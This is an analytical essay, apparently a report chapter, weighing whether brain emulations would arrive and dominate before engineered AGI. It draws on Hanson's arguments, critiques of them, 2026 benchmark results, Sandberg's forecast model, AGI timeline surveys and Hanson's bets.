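Ems would have no jobs if AI that wasn't copied from a brain could do the same work for less. Critics who expect this often compare brains with birds. In *Against Whole Brain Emulation*, Tyler says engineers took some inspiration from nature, which showed that flight was possible, but they didn't learn to fly by scanning birds. Jets and helicopters have little in common with sparrows. Similarly, he says, submarines don't closely resemble fish, and nobody made a water filter by scanning a kidney. He thinks it would be very strange if machine intelligence turned out to be much like ours.

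### What aviators took from birds

Early aviators did learn from birds. The German engineer Otto Lilienthal studied the curved wings of storks, published a book on bird flight in 1889 and built gliders with curved wings. Wilbur Wright noticed that soaring birds keep their balance by twisting the tips of their wings, and he and his brother Orville built a wing that the pilot could twist with cables.

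They ignored the flapping. A bird's wings hold it up and push it forward at the same time, but the English inventor George Cayley had realised by about 1800 that a machine could do the two jobs separately, with a fixed wing for lift and something else for thrust. The lift L on a wing is

L = ½ρv²SC

where ρ is the density of the air, v the speed, S the area of the wing, and C a number that depends on the wing's shape and angle. In 1901 the Wrights tested about 200 model wings in a home-made wind tunnel. Doubling the speed quadruples the lift, so a plane with a powerful engine can manage with small, rigid wings, and nothing in the formula requires feathers or muscles.

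Engineering something directly is better than copying it when engineers have a principle that tells them which features of the original they can leave out. Nobody has such a principle for drafting a contract.

Without such a principle, reusing the original can be better, as Tyler's own example of the kidney shows. Engineers understand well how a dialysis machine filters blood, yet patients generally live longer with a transplanted kidney. A surgeon who knows how to connect a kidney doesn't need to know how to build one.

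Even in aviation, copying has sometimes worked better than original design. In 1945 Stalin ordered Andrei Tupolev to copy the American B-29 bombers that had made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East. Tupolev's engineers understood flight, but the B-29 was years ahead of anything they could design, and their copy flew within two years. They had to recalculate the strength and weight of parts all over the aircraft, because American factories measured sheet metal in fractions of an inch and Soviet factories used millimetres. Copying a mind from cells to chips involves a far bigger change of material.

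Copying a working brain makes sense if nobody can design its equal and copying costs less than learning to design one. But the first human connectome alone might cost $100 billion, and there is little reason to copy the brain if engineers can design something as good.

### Tyler's other arguments

Tyler rejects the idea that somebody will scan a brain and run it before any other route to intelligent machines works, though he doesn't object to studying the brain for clues. He concedes that nobody knows how long it will take to engineer intelligence, and that an em would arrive already trained. But he thinks training is slow only for robots that have to practise in the real world. He also thinks a machine can learn very quickly if its data are on the internet, which was a good guess for an essay that seems to predate modern language models.

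His economic argument has also aged well. He expected the money to come from organisations such as search engine companies, hedge funds and intelligence agencies, which he said would want an enormous system with superhuman abilities rather than a human-sized mind that needs a body. He added that whole-brain emulation doesn't work yet, so it has no applications to attract funding. This is probably his best point, because half an em of a lawyer can't do half her work, while a mediocre language model can already draft emails and earn money to help fund its successor.

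The technical arguments are weaker. Like Lee, Tyler rejects the comparison with a software emulator, but for a different reason. He says programmers write an emulator when most of the complexity is in the program they want to move. In a brain, he argues, most of it comes from the fine structure of the tissue and from the environment, while the large-scale structure mostly organises itself. But the environment affects the synapses, which a scan is supposed to capture. An em's synapses would need nearly five million times as much storage as the genome, so by size, at least, most of the complexity is in what Hanson wants to move. The rules that the cells follow could still be short, even though they are hard to discover.

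Tyler also calls the brain's design awful because it connects cells by point-to-point cables, which no telephone engineer would try to do for callers. But the brain makes only about one in 40 million of the possible connections between its neurons. Connecting all 86 billion neurons to one another would indeed be absurd, since it would take about 7 × 10²¹ connections.

He doubts that anyone would buy a toilet-cleaning robot whose ambition is to emigrate to Australia and become a TV star, or want machines that get angry and have breakdowns. Employers could avoid some of these problems by choosing whom to copy. He also suspects that brain emulation is mainly a public relations exercise, and cites IBM as an example. When IBM announced in 2009 that it had simulated a cortex on the scale of a cat's, Henry Markram of the Blue Brain Project made a similar criticism, publicly calling the announcement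 a PR stunt.

### The brain as a finished investment

Hanson argues for copying the brain on the grounds that its software already exists. In *How Does Brain Code Differ?* he describes that software as the product of a lifetime's learning inside a system that evolved over eons, and so of an enormous investment in the search for useful code. Programmers started from almost nothing a few decades ago. In a later Overcoming Bias post that builds on this account, he concludes that for a long time artificial software would need "unrealistically large investments" to match brains at what brains do best.

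We can very roughly estimate the computation that went into producing human intelligence. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in 30 years. In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in evolutionary history had performed something like 10⁴¹. No company could repeat a search of that size. But OpenAI used about 3 × 10²³ operations to train its language model GPT-3 in 2020, and outside estimates for GPT-4, which it released in 2023, are around 2 × 10²⁵, about twenty times as many as a person's brain performs in 30 years.

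If engineering intelligence takes only as much computation as a human brain uses to learn over a lifetime, AI companies have already used many times that amount. They also don't have to repeat some of evolution's work, because they train their models on text written by people with evolved brains.

### Does software decay?

Hanson also thinks that artificial software ages badly. In Overcoming Bias' *Why Does Software Rot?*, he hypothesizes that systems that adapt to their circumstances tend to become more fragile and harder to adapt to new ones. Programmers therefore keep rewriting similar programs from scratch. He says that what a brain learns in a lifetime also becomes less flexible with age, but that the older machinery that does the learning shows little sign of decay.

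The computer scientist Daniel Lemire (2015) disagreed. Programmers have patched the web server Apache so heavily that its name is a pun on "a patchy server." Linux began as a way to run Unix on one kind of PC, and after decades of changes it runs much of the internet and underlies Android. Lemire credits techniques such as automated testing and version control, which records every change so that programmers can undo it.

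Hanson replied that Linux and Apache lasted because they kept their core architecture, which happened to suit a stable problem. People can add content to such a system indefinitely, but they usually have to start again when a problem needs a different architecture. This is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis hard to test. Unless someone can say beforehand which parts of a program are its architecture, Hanson can explain any program's survival by saying that its architecture never had to change.

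He made the same case to a software company in 2025. According to Scalable Path's *Why Software Eventually Rots and How to Beat the Clock*, he distinguishes rot from technical debt, which results from cutting corners. Programmers can go back and fix the shortcuts, but even careful work adds connections between parts, and each one makes later changes harder. His hosts suggested replacing an old system piece by piece until none of the original remains. He agreed that this works but said it only delays the system's end, and that very few systems last 40 or 50 years without a complete rewrite.

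If he is right, the damage depends on what a rewrite costs. A program might cost $1 million to maintain in its first year and 20 per cent more each year after that. If a rewrite costs $10 million, the cheapest policy is to rewrite the program every seven years, at an average total cost of $3.3 million a year. If AI cuts the price of a rewrite to $1 million, the cheapest policy is to rewrite every three years, and the average falls to $1.5 million. AI companies already train new models from scratch when old ones no longer suit them. Hanson himself noted in *Software Rot & the Economics of Code (2025)* that society stays healthy by replacing old firms, and suggested that software may need the same treatment.

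Hanson's prediction about machine-written code is becoming easier to check because researchers have begun to study how AI coders handle repeated changes to the same program. Slides from MIT CSAIL link some failures to the size of the file being edited and recommend dividing programs into independent units, which is also the usual advice to human programmers.

Ems would decay too, which is why Hanson limits the length of their careers. In another post on Overcoming Bias, he argues that firms, legal systems and networks trained by machine learning also decay. The clearest exception he finds is generalist species, which have kept adapting for eons, and he suspects that this ability was very hard to evolve. If so, the brain's learning machinery would be hard to match, but only for engineers who need one system to last that long.

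### What happened after 2020

Hanson's argument implies that engineers without a brain scan should have had to build mental skills slowly, through many specialised tools, and that broad competence should have stayed out of reach. In the Overcoming Bias post about unrealistically large investments, he called it "pretty crazy" to expect one team to find an insight that would quickly produce a system better than everything else at nearly all mental work.

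No team has found such an insight, and AI has improved in many steps at several rival companies. But broad skill didn't come from assembling specialised tools either. GPT-3 was a single network with 175 billion adjustable numbers, called weights. Its training consisted of predicting the next fragment of a word in one passage of text after another. After each batch, the training program moved every weight θ slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error L:

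θ ← θ − η ∂L/∂θ

where η sets the size of the step. Nobody taught GPT-3 separately to translate, summarise or answer trivia questions, but it could do all of these to some extent, because each helps to predict text. Later models also learn by trial and error on maths and programming problems whose answers a computer can check.

Developers could even forecast what a bigger network would gain. DeepMind researchers reported in 2022 that the average prediction error roughly follows

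L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training text, and E, A and B are constants. Making both the network and the text ten times larger cuts the last two terms by about half. The formula guides design much as the Wrights' wind-tunnel measurements did, but it doesn't say which skills a network will acquire.

No one fully understands how the trained networks work, either. In Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, the computer scientist David Bau calls this "one of the mysteries of AI". The engineers knew how to make a network learn, and it learned the rest through training, so they didn't need a copy of a mind or a theory of one. The comparison with flight doesn't capture this, because training a network is more like breeding a bird than designing an aircraft.

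Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, defended this approach in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Sutton drew on decades of AI history, as Buchanan (2026) recalls in *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026*. In chess, Go, speech recognition and vision, programs that learned or searched with ever more computing power had overtaken programs that relied on experts' knowledge.

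Hanson was right that the investment would be enormous. If the world has the equivalent of 40 million H100 chips, as AI 2027 projected for the end of this year, renting them at $2 an hour would cost about $700 billion a year. These chips are now running, though spending on this scale would probably have looked unrealistic when Hanson wrote.

### Four measures from 2026

*Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026) follows PostTrainBench, which tests whether an AI system can improve a freely available language model by training it further. *AI #170*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, gives results from DeepSWE, a test of longer programming tasks, and from an attempt by Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus to solve open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Remote Labor Index measures how many real freelance projects an AI system completes to a standard that a client would accept. Mowshowitz's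 *AI #175* reports that scores on this index rose sharply with Anthropic's Claude Fable.

| Measure | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| PostTrainBench | 44.7 per cent in August 2026, up from 9.9 per cent for the best system of September 2025 | One narrow job with a score to aim at |
| DeepSWE | 70 per cent for the best model, GPT-5.5 | Programming only, and just three models scored above 32 per cent |
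| Open Erdős problems | 9 of 353 solved, for a few hundred dollars each | The other 97 per cent remained unsolved in that attempt |
| Remote Labor Index | Sharp rise in 2026, from 2.5 per cent at its launch in October 2025 | Self-contained projects, with no clients to get to know |

Locus, a system from the company Intology that directs Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, holds the PostTrainBench record. Opus 5 alone scored 34.1 per cent, so almost a quarter of Locus's score came from how Intology organised the work. The benchmark's designers verified the result and checked for cheating, which makes it more credible than most company claims.

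DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said that solving Erdős problems is not "true invention" and that AGI is nowhere near. In *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?*, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) describes the fear, dread and excitement mathematicians have since felt after AI tools produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and a batch of other results. He is an economist reporting the mood and does not check the proofs.

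These results come from tasks with clear goals and, in most cases, checkable answers, but much office work has neither. One piece of evidence in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* is that AI still struggles to run a business.

### How Hanson sees language models

Hanson now uses language models. In a comment that thezvi quotes, he compares them to research assistants who sit beside him all the time and do what he tells them. He says they offer decent first efforts but "can't be trusted on their own". He responded to the Erdős results by asking what the average problem was worth in dollars. In 2025 he predicted that if AI made a programmer ten times as productive, the programmer would earn much more, because the world's demand for software is almost limitless.

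In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson recalls that impressive demonstrations drew him out of graduate school and into nine years of AI research in the 1980s. He says similar demonstrations have appeared every decade since 1950, so he watches how many dollars AI earns. When GPT-3 was still in the news, he guessed that emulation was "a bit more likely" than language models to reach human level first.

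Income is the right measure of dominance as this report defines it, but machines' share of income can be smaller than their share of the work. In Hanson's wage formula, competition between copies pushes a worker's pay down towards the cost of hardware. An AI system that drafted a $500 contract for $5 would add only $5 to AI's income while taking $500 from a lawyer.

### What engineered AI still does badly

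Unreliability is the most damaging weakness of current AI systems. If a job has 100 steps and a system gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, it finishes without an error only 37 per cent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰), unless it catches its own mistakes. The 2026 book *Future of Truth* included more than half a dozen fake or misattributed quotations because its author trusted ChatGPT. But the issue of thezvi that reports this also mentions a lawyer who found earlier models unusable because they invented things, then came around to GPT-5.5 Pro.

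Engineered AI also needs far more examples than people do. A child has heard perhaps 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 models in 2024 on about 15 trillion word fragments, or roughly 100,000 times as much language. The comparison is a little unfair, since children also see and touch things and inherit a brain that evolved to learn. A trained model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, but this doesn't normally change its weights. Unless it keeps notes, it starts the next conversation with its old knowledge but no memory of the previous conversation. An accurate em would learn from few examples, as people do, if its makers got the learning rules right.

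The brain's third advantage is energy efficiency, but an em would not inherit it. That efficiency comes from the brain's cells and chemistry, which emulation replaces with arithmetic. Training GPT-3 took about 1,300 megawatt-hours of electricity, roughly 240 times what a human brain uses in 30 years. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, as much as 35 brains. But an em on today's hardware would need about 20,000 of those chips, which could draw 14 megawatts, as much as 700,000 brains.

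### Imitating people without copying their brains

Language models do get some information from brains, because they learn from what people write. But they get only what is written down, so the model trained on a diary has to invent any memory the diary omits. Zanichelli and colleagues attribute this to an "information bottleneck", whose size is easy to estimate. Someone who speaks 16,000 words a day for 60 years produces about 350 million words, or some 2 gigabytes of text. That is less than a millionth of the storage an em would need, so even a transcript of everything a person ever said could not determine the state of her brain.

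An employer may not need the parts of a mind that writing leaves out. A model trained on the writing of millions of people misses nearly all their private memories but learns much of what they have in common, including how to draft a contract. Lawyers have to teach the law to one another, so it is in books. Training on text is more limiting for skills that nobody writes down, such as sensing when a client is about to change her mind.

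Zanichelli and colleagues also expect a diary model to fail in situations unlike those in its training text. That is reasonable for a model that only imitates, but less so for one that has since been trained on problems with checkable answers, because a proof that no mathematician had found could not have been copied from the training text.

Maximilian Schons told the Allen Institute that language models are "brain simulators" in a sense, since they replicate some human behaviour with a different architecture. Psychologists already use them as stand-ins for human participants. Nautilus' *Why Are We Using Machines to Study Our Inner Lives?* cites a study in which exploratory research with language models cost $2,125, compared with an estimated $375,000 with people. Nobody claims the stand-ins are replicas of human minds, and the article warns that they could steer researchers away from questions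 whose answers the models can't predict.

Language models also resemble people only in some respects. In *AI is only human*, Klement describes tests by Bini and colleagues (2026) in which GPT, Claude and Gemini showed clear human biases in choosing between options, such as giving losses more weight than equal gains. But on statistical questions, where people also make predictable mistakes, generative models almost always gave the rational answer. An em would make the same mistakes on both kinds of question as the person it was copied from.

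*Guardian Angels* (Gwern 2025) proposes a more personal kind of imitation, in which language models try to emulate one user's values and preferences "in the spirit of uploading", to assist the user rather than replace her. The model would keep learning from her as they worked and would ask questions chosen to reveal the most about her. Good questions use the bottleneck efficiently but can't remove it. A yes-or-no answer conveys at most one bit, so a million of them would fill only 125 kilobytes, though that might be enough to predict which emails she wants to answer.

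### What AI has borrowed from the brain

The networks behind modern AI descend from a simplified model of the neuron that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima designed an image-recognition network based on discoveries about the visual cortex of cats, and its descendants led image recognition for years. DeepMind's program for playing Atari games, best known from its 2015 version, learned partly by replaying stored experiences, which resembles a process in the hippocampus.

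Ideas have also travelled the other way. One method of learning by trial and error uses the difference between the reward a system expected and what it got:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is the immediate reward, V is the reward expected from a given situation onwards, and γ discounts the future. Computer scientists had developed this method by the 1980s, drawing on the psychology of animal learning. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz and colleagues showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys fire much as the formula predicts.

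The newest systems draw less on neuroscience. The transformer, the design behind most language models since 2017, came from work on machine translation, and nobody has shown that brains adjust their synapses by the procedure used to train it. In 2020, one group kept a car in its lane using a network with 19 control neurons, inspired by the worm's nervous system. But such small networks have not replaced transformers in the leading language models.

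There may be more to borrow, particularly to address the weaknesses above. The Allen Institute hopes that brain emulation will lead to AI that learns more efficiently and uses less energy. *Large Language Models and Cognitive Science* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes as promising the combination of language models with cognitive architectures, which are programs that divide thinking into parts such as memory and attention, as psychologists do. So far these are mostly hopes, but AI researchers can test ideas quickly. Bau says it can take five years to study a handful of neurons in a mouse, whereas a computer scientist can record billions of signals from an artificial network in minutes.

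AI companies could borrow findings from em research, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to sell ems. To make an em that learns, researchers must first discover the rules by which synapses change. If those rules explain why people learn from so few examples, an AI company could try them in its own networks without scanning a brain.

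## Would ems arrive before AGI?

If ems come first, they only have to compete with human workers, and an em charging $20 an hour would easily undercut a lawyer charging $200. If AGI comes first, competition between its copies will already have pushed the price of legal work down towards the cost of AI hardware. Ems would then have to match that price or find work AGI can't do.

Hanson cares more about whether ems arrive before AGI than about when they arrive. He writes in *Researcher Returns Diminish* that his estimate of "within roughly a century" for ems isn't central to his argument. It would still hold if ems took many centuries, as long as they arrived before engineered AI reached human level.

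### When could somebody build an em?

The most explicit forecast comes from Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. In his model, the first em arrives in the year

T = max(H, S + s, S + n)

where H is the first year in which a project can afford a big enough computer, S is the year in which large-scale work on scanning human brains begins, and s and n are the years that scanning and neuroscience then take. The em has to wait for whichever finishes last. Sandberg didn't know any of these values, so he drew them at random 100,000 times:

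- S was equally likely to be any year in the three decades after 2014.
- s averaged 10 years, with a standard deviation of 10.
- n had a standard deviation of 30 years, because he found neuroscience the hardest part to estimate.
- H depended on the level of detail, on a computer budget of between $1 million and $1 billion, and on how fast computing would get cheaper.

For the last of these, he used two sets of historical data and assumed that progress would eventually level off. He also tried a curve that never levels off. The dates below cover only the scenarios that produce an em.

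| Computing trend | A quarter have an em by | Half by | Three quarters by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main data, levelling off | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 |
| Older data, levelling off | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 |
| Steady exponential growth | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 |

In the main version, only 2.4 per cent of scenarios have an em before 2040, and in a fifth of all scenarios computers never become good enough to run one.

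In *Computing Cost Floor Soon*, Hanson objected that an early version had computing costs nearing a permanent floor by about 2040, which he called "crazy implausible". But removing the floor made the median date 50 years later, because a single exponential follows the slow long-run trend and misses the faster progress after 2000.

Hardware is the last requirement to be met in 56 per cent of the main scenarios, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent. These shares now look wrong, because the 20,000 H100 chips in the earlier estimate would cost about $600 million at roughly $30,000 each, which is already within Sandberg's budget. An em that needed ten times as many chips would cost $6 billion, so hardware could still cause some delay, but scanning and neuroscience now seem more likely to be last. Nobody has started scanning human brains on an industrial scale. Assuming that this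 starts between now and 2044 moves the average start date from 2029 to 2035.

Sandberg admits that the inputs are largely his own guesses, so 2064 is best read as one well-informed person's opinion. Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, adds that most forecasts consider only a fraction of the technologies an em needs, and that any of the others could be a bottleneck. Sandberg, for instance, treats fixing, cutting, staining, imaging and tracing as a single scanning step. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) names tiny probes that could collect data inside a living brain as one of the two largest uncertainties about whether ems will arrive by 2063. No such probes can yet record more than a tiny part of a human brain.

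Schons gives more recent dates. He calls his dates for mice and humans optimistic, and they depend on someone first emulating a brain with under a million neurons, such as a fly's.

| Brain | Date | Cost | Possible overrun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly or young zebrafish | 2029 to 2034 | About $100 million | Not given |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | Ten years, and ten times the cost |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions | 20 to 50 years, and ten times the cost |

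The date for a human model could therefore slip to almost 2100. Schons also expects the first one to be generic, because its makers would have to pool data from many brains. Copying a particular person's memories and personality is "yet another step up the speculation ladder". A generic brain would not be an em in Hanson's sense, and it would not know any law. Its owner could raise and educate it once and then copy it, but giving it 25 years of experience would take five years even at five times human speed.

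### When do forecasters expect AGI?

Forecasts for AGI vary partly because people define it differently. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and "superforecasters" (people with good forecasting records), uses a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The institute has warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

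In July 2026, the forecast on Metaculus, a forecasting platform, for the "first general AI system" was October 2032. To qualify, a single system has to pass a long Turing test against expert judges and assemble a model car, among other things. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects faster progress. *The Decoder* reported in May 2026 that he saw a roughly 60 per cent chance of an AI building its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. That would be a milestone in AI research, but not necessarily AGI.

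Other forecasts focus on AI's economic effects. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* compares two researchers' dates for US growth above 5 per cent a year. Matthew Barnett's median is 2035 to 2040. Ege Erdil's is later, at 2055 to 2060, because he thinks common sense, acting independently and physical tasks are harder for AI than maths and coding. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, economists gave exceptionally rapid AI progress by 2030 a 14 per cent chance and expected GDP to stay close to its historical trend.

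We can compare these dates with Sandberg's main scenarios.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Median | Sandberg's scenarios with an em by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | One system passes a set of tests | 2032 | Almost none |
| Barnett | US growth above 5 per cent | 2035 to 2040 | At most 2.4 per cent |
| Superforecasters and experts | AI outperforms top professionals | 2047 to 2050 | Between 2.4 and 25 per cent |
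| Erdil | US growth above 5 per cent | 2055 to 2060 | Between a quarter and a half |

In every row of the table, AGI probably arrives before ems, and the last column overstates ems' chances because it leaves out the scenarios in which no em ever arrives. Ems have their best chance of arriving first in the panel's remaining 20 per cent, in which AGI has not clearly arrived by 2100. But some causes of a late AGI, such as a long shortage of chips, would also delay ems.

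### Hanson's odds

Hanson expected ems to arrive first because he thought engineered AI was much further away. He asked AI researchers how far their own subfields had come towards human ability in the past 20 years, and a typical answer was 5 to 10 per cent of the way. At that pace, reaching human ability would take two to four centuries in total. The extrapolation was reasonable, but it assumed that progress would continue at the same rate. A reader's later comment under *Researcher Returns Diminish* that the post has aged badly is hard to dispute.

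In the language-model era, Hanson gave 2150 as his median date for human-level AI of any kind, including ems, and said he was pretty sure it would not come within 30 years. The 2150 date is some decades later than his estimate to Horgan of "roughly a century" for the technologies behind ems. According to AISafety.info's *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, he still believed in 2024 that ems would arrive before other cheap AGI.

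In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expected his analysis to be a useful guide to at least 30 per cent of futures in which his main assumptions hold, and to at least 5 per cent of all futures. Taken at face value, these figures imply about a one-in-six chance that the assumptions hold.

Three years later he raised the estimate from 5 per cent to 80 per cent and offered to bet at even odds. He changed his mind because of his theory that brains are better integrated than software and his view that no single team will invent AGI. Nothing had happened in brain scanning to justify such a large increase.

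The 80 per cent claim is also weaker than it looks. The bet he proposed would run only from the point when an em costs no more than a median human worker, so he could not lose if ems never became that cheap. He added that his book would still be relevant if ems collected just 10 per cent of world income, which falls well short of dominance.

### Two bets on the order

Hanson made an even-odds bet with Joshua Fox on which kind of AGI will dominate first. They will settle it when machines with at least human-level general intelligence control more computing power than ordinary humans do, counting human brains as computers. Fox pays Hanson if AGI derived from brain emulations controls more of that power than other AGI does at that point; otherwise, Hanson pays Fox. The loser owes whatever $3,000 invested in stock index funds at the time of the bet is worth at settlement.

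They later added a test for mixed cases. A judge would decide whether the winning AGI is closer to an emulation of the cell connections in one particular brain or to the general algorithms in AI journals. The bet is void if its terms no longer make sense. Measuring by computing power favors Hanson, because one em needs so many chips that ems could control most of the world's computing while doing little of the world's work.

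Hanson's other bet is with Barnett, over whether ems will come before "de novo AGI" (AGI built from scratch). Barnett put the question to Metaculus users in *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*. In late 2024, 71 forecasters collectively gave Hanson a 3 per cent chance of winning. They are a small, self-selected group, but their figure is close to the probability of an em before 2040 in Sandberg's model.

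Metaculus users also gave Hanson a 1 per cent chance of winning a third bet, that OpenAI's GPT models would earn less than $1 billion from customers before 2025. OpenAI easily passed that figure. This counts against him more than a missed benchmark would, because income is the measure he recommends.

### How long would a lead last?

Some critics think ems would hardly benefit from coming first, because they would invent AGI within hours. In Hanson's account of their argument, a million em researchers, each 100 times as good as the average, run at a million times human speed. If only a thousand average people had worked on AI at any one time before, progress would become 100 billion times faster, and three centuries of research would take a tenth of a second.

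He replies that an em running a million times faster costs at least a million times as much, so the economy would have to grow enormously before anyone could pay for a million of them. He adds that progress grows more slowly than the number of researchers. In some measured cases, it grows more like the square root of that number.

The square root alone isn't enough to support his argument. The square root of 100 billion is about 316,000, and research that many times faster would still finish three centuries' work in about eight hours. His argument depends on his point about cost. If the early em economy could afford a million average researchers at human speed, a thousand times as many as before, progress would be about 32 times faster and three centuries' work would take nine and a half years.

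But that assumes AGI is still three centuries away when ems arrive. If only ten years of ordinary progress remained, the same million ems would finish the work in about four months. The em economy Hanson describes would double about four times in that period, instead of the ten or more times he expects. Ems would have a substantial era only if they arrived decades before engineered AI would have reached human level without them.

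### Five hundred people against an industry

Zanichelli and colleagues counted fewer than 500 people working directly on emulation. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, puts the field's funding in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. Renting the world's AI chips would cost $700 billion a year, more than 20,000 times emulation's funding if that funding is $30 million.

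Schons thinks that roughly $100 million in extra funding could turn scattered work on flies and fish into an industrial pipeline that scans and records many whole brains. Renting the AI chips for about 75 minutes would cost as much. The American National Institutes of Health has a larger programme, but it aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a full mouse wiring diagram by 2033, a year after the Metaculus date for AGI.

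The memo's author agrees that spending hundreds of billions of dollars on emulation would make it arrive sooner, but doesn't expect anyone to spend that much before AGI arrives.

### Would brain research produce AI first?

Even a well-funded em project might do more to advance AGI than ems. Anna Salamon, Luke Muehlhauser and Nick Bostrom have each argued that somebody who understands the brain well enough to copy it will probably be able to build brain-inspired AI first. An AI designer can take one useful principle from the brain without getting almost everything else right, as a copy must. AISafety.info compares this to building a mechanical bird around 1900. Someone whose bird mostly worked could have turned it into a simpler, fixed-wing aeroplane.

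*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that most emulation projects that make progress will solve roughly 5 to 95 per cent of the problems involved, which would mostly help engineered AI. Solving nearly all of them would produce an em.

Hanson's reply follows from his comparison with software emulators, which work without anyone understanding the old program. Mapping a brain likewise doesn't explain how it works. Biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram for 40 years, and it has contributed almost nothing to the leading AI systems. In *Researcher Returns Diminish*, Hanson doubts that even working ems, whose makers could inspect every circuit, would double the speed of AI research, because programmers find it very hard to learn from other people's tangled code.

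Both sides are partly right, because some work on ems would help AI companies more than other work. Better microscopes and tracing software produce maps of the brain's wiring, which are of little use to an AI company. The rules by which synapses change would be more useful. If neuroscientists discover these rules long before anyone can scan a human brain, AI companies will have years to use them. If scanners and computers are ready before the rules are discovered, ems could follow the discovery within months. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Bostrom makes the related point that the order in which scanning, hardware and modelling mature determines how much warning people get.

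The effect may be small in either case. The memo includes a very rough estimate that spending $100 million on emulation would bring AGI forward by about a day, since neuroscience now contributes so little to AI. Engineered AI is ahead mainly because of its own methods.

### How quickly could AGI build an em?

AGI could also speed up emulation. If AGI arrives in 2032, the first human em might come before the late 2040s. AI could do nearly all the proofreading, which would otherwise cost trillions of dollars, and could design better experiments and simulations. The memo still estimates that the first em would take at least six months after superintelligent AI arrived, and more realistically over a year, because three steps involve living or dead tissue and largely have to happen in sequence.

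1. **Learning the rules.** Researchers would grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, fix them and read out their molecules. The neurons take one to three months to mature, and each can supply only one measurement because reading it out destroys it. A million measurements might cost $100 million and a hundred million $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many an em would need. Simulating the molecules instead would cost at least a thousand times more per measurement with current methods.
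2. **Testing on mice.** A human scan destroys the brain, so the team would first have to show that its scans of mice recorded the right things. Even an optimistic cycle of building, testing and correcting takes two months, and a cautious team might repeat the work on monkeys.
3. **Scanning a person.** The chemical preparation takes several weeks, however clever the planner is. The imaging can go faster with more microscopes. The memo assumes 16,000 of them for a one-year scan, so a three-month scan would need about 64,000.

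The third step looks too optimistic. The figure of 16,000 microscopes is based on the speed of ExA-SPIM, whose images are too coarse for tracing. At the speed already achieved with sharper images, a one-year scan would require about 900,000 microscopes. An advanced AI might well design better ones, but factories would still have to build them.

The six-month figure also assumes that everything works the first time and that somebody spends about $10 billion on equipment. Testing whether the em stays sane would add more time, since an em running at five times human speed takes ten weeks to experience a year. Schons also doubts that AI would shorten the work greatly. He expects it to speed up some parts enormously, but the pipeline has dozens of interdependent steps, and much of the skill comes from years at a laboratory bench.

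The memo estimates that spending $100 million on ems before AGI would bring the first em forward by only about nine days, because AI would soon redo most of the work the money had paid for.

Hanson expects human-level AI of any kind to make the economy double every few months. If the first em arrived a year after AGI and the economy doubled every three months in between, the economy would be 16 times larger by then, and AGI would already be doing most of the jobs that the em could do.

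## Could ems still dominate if AGI came first?

Hanson thinks ems could still find a place if they arrived after AGI. He points out that new technologies often leave plenty of room for old ones. People still walk, build with wood, wear wool and read paper books, and only about half the world's people live in cities, ten thousand years after the first cities appeared. Some new technologies do take over almost completely, as asphalt did from gravel on busy roads.

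In his account, whether an old technology survives depends on how large the new one's average advantage is relative to how much that advantage varies between uses. Mental work covers an enormous range of tasks, and both brains and programs come in many varieties. That suggests brains could still do some tasks long after computers do most of the work.

The hardware of human brains hardly improves, though, while computers get better every year. Hanson concedes that this could make people lose to computers at nearly all tasks, however varied the tasks are. Ems would remove this disadvantage by running on the same hardware as AI, so he expects them to win back many jobs that people had recently lost to computers.

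He says that human brains earn more than half of world income today. If mental work kept that share, the 10 per cent of world income that would keep his scenario relevant would be less than a fifth of the pay for mental work. Ems would need to earn most of that pay to be dominant.

### Does gradual progress protect ems?

The argument relies on Hanson's view that AI improves through many small steps rather than one team's sudden insight. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he cites research finding that most innovation consists of "lots of little things". *How Lumpy AI Services?* repeats the point against the fear that one small system could rapidly improve itself and take over. In *How deviant recent AI progress lumpiness*, he says that an abnormal concentration of citations on a few recent AI papers could change his mind.

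The assumption of gradual progress has held up fairly well so far, but gradual progress alone doesn't stop machines from overtaking people. A cost that falls by 3 per cent a month never drops suddenly, but after ten years it is down by 97 per cent. In *What will remain for people to do*, Susskind describes gradual "task encroachment", in which machines take over one task after another until, in the limit, they do every economically useful task more productively than people. Hanson's argument needs AI to improve slowly or to stall at whatever brains do best, and gradual progress guarantees neither.

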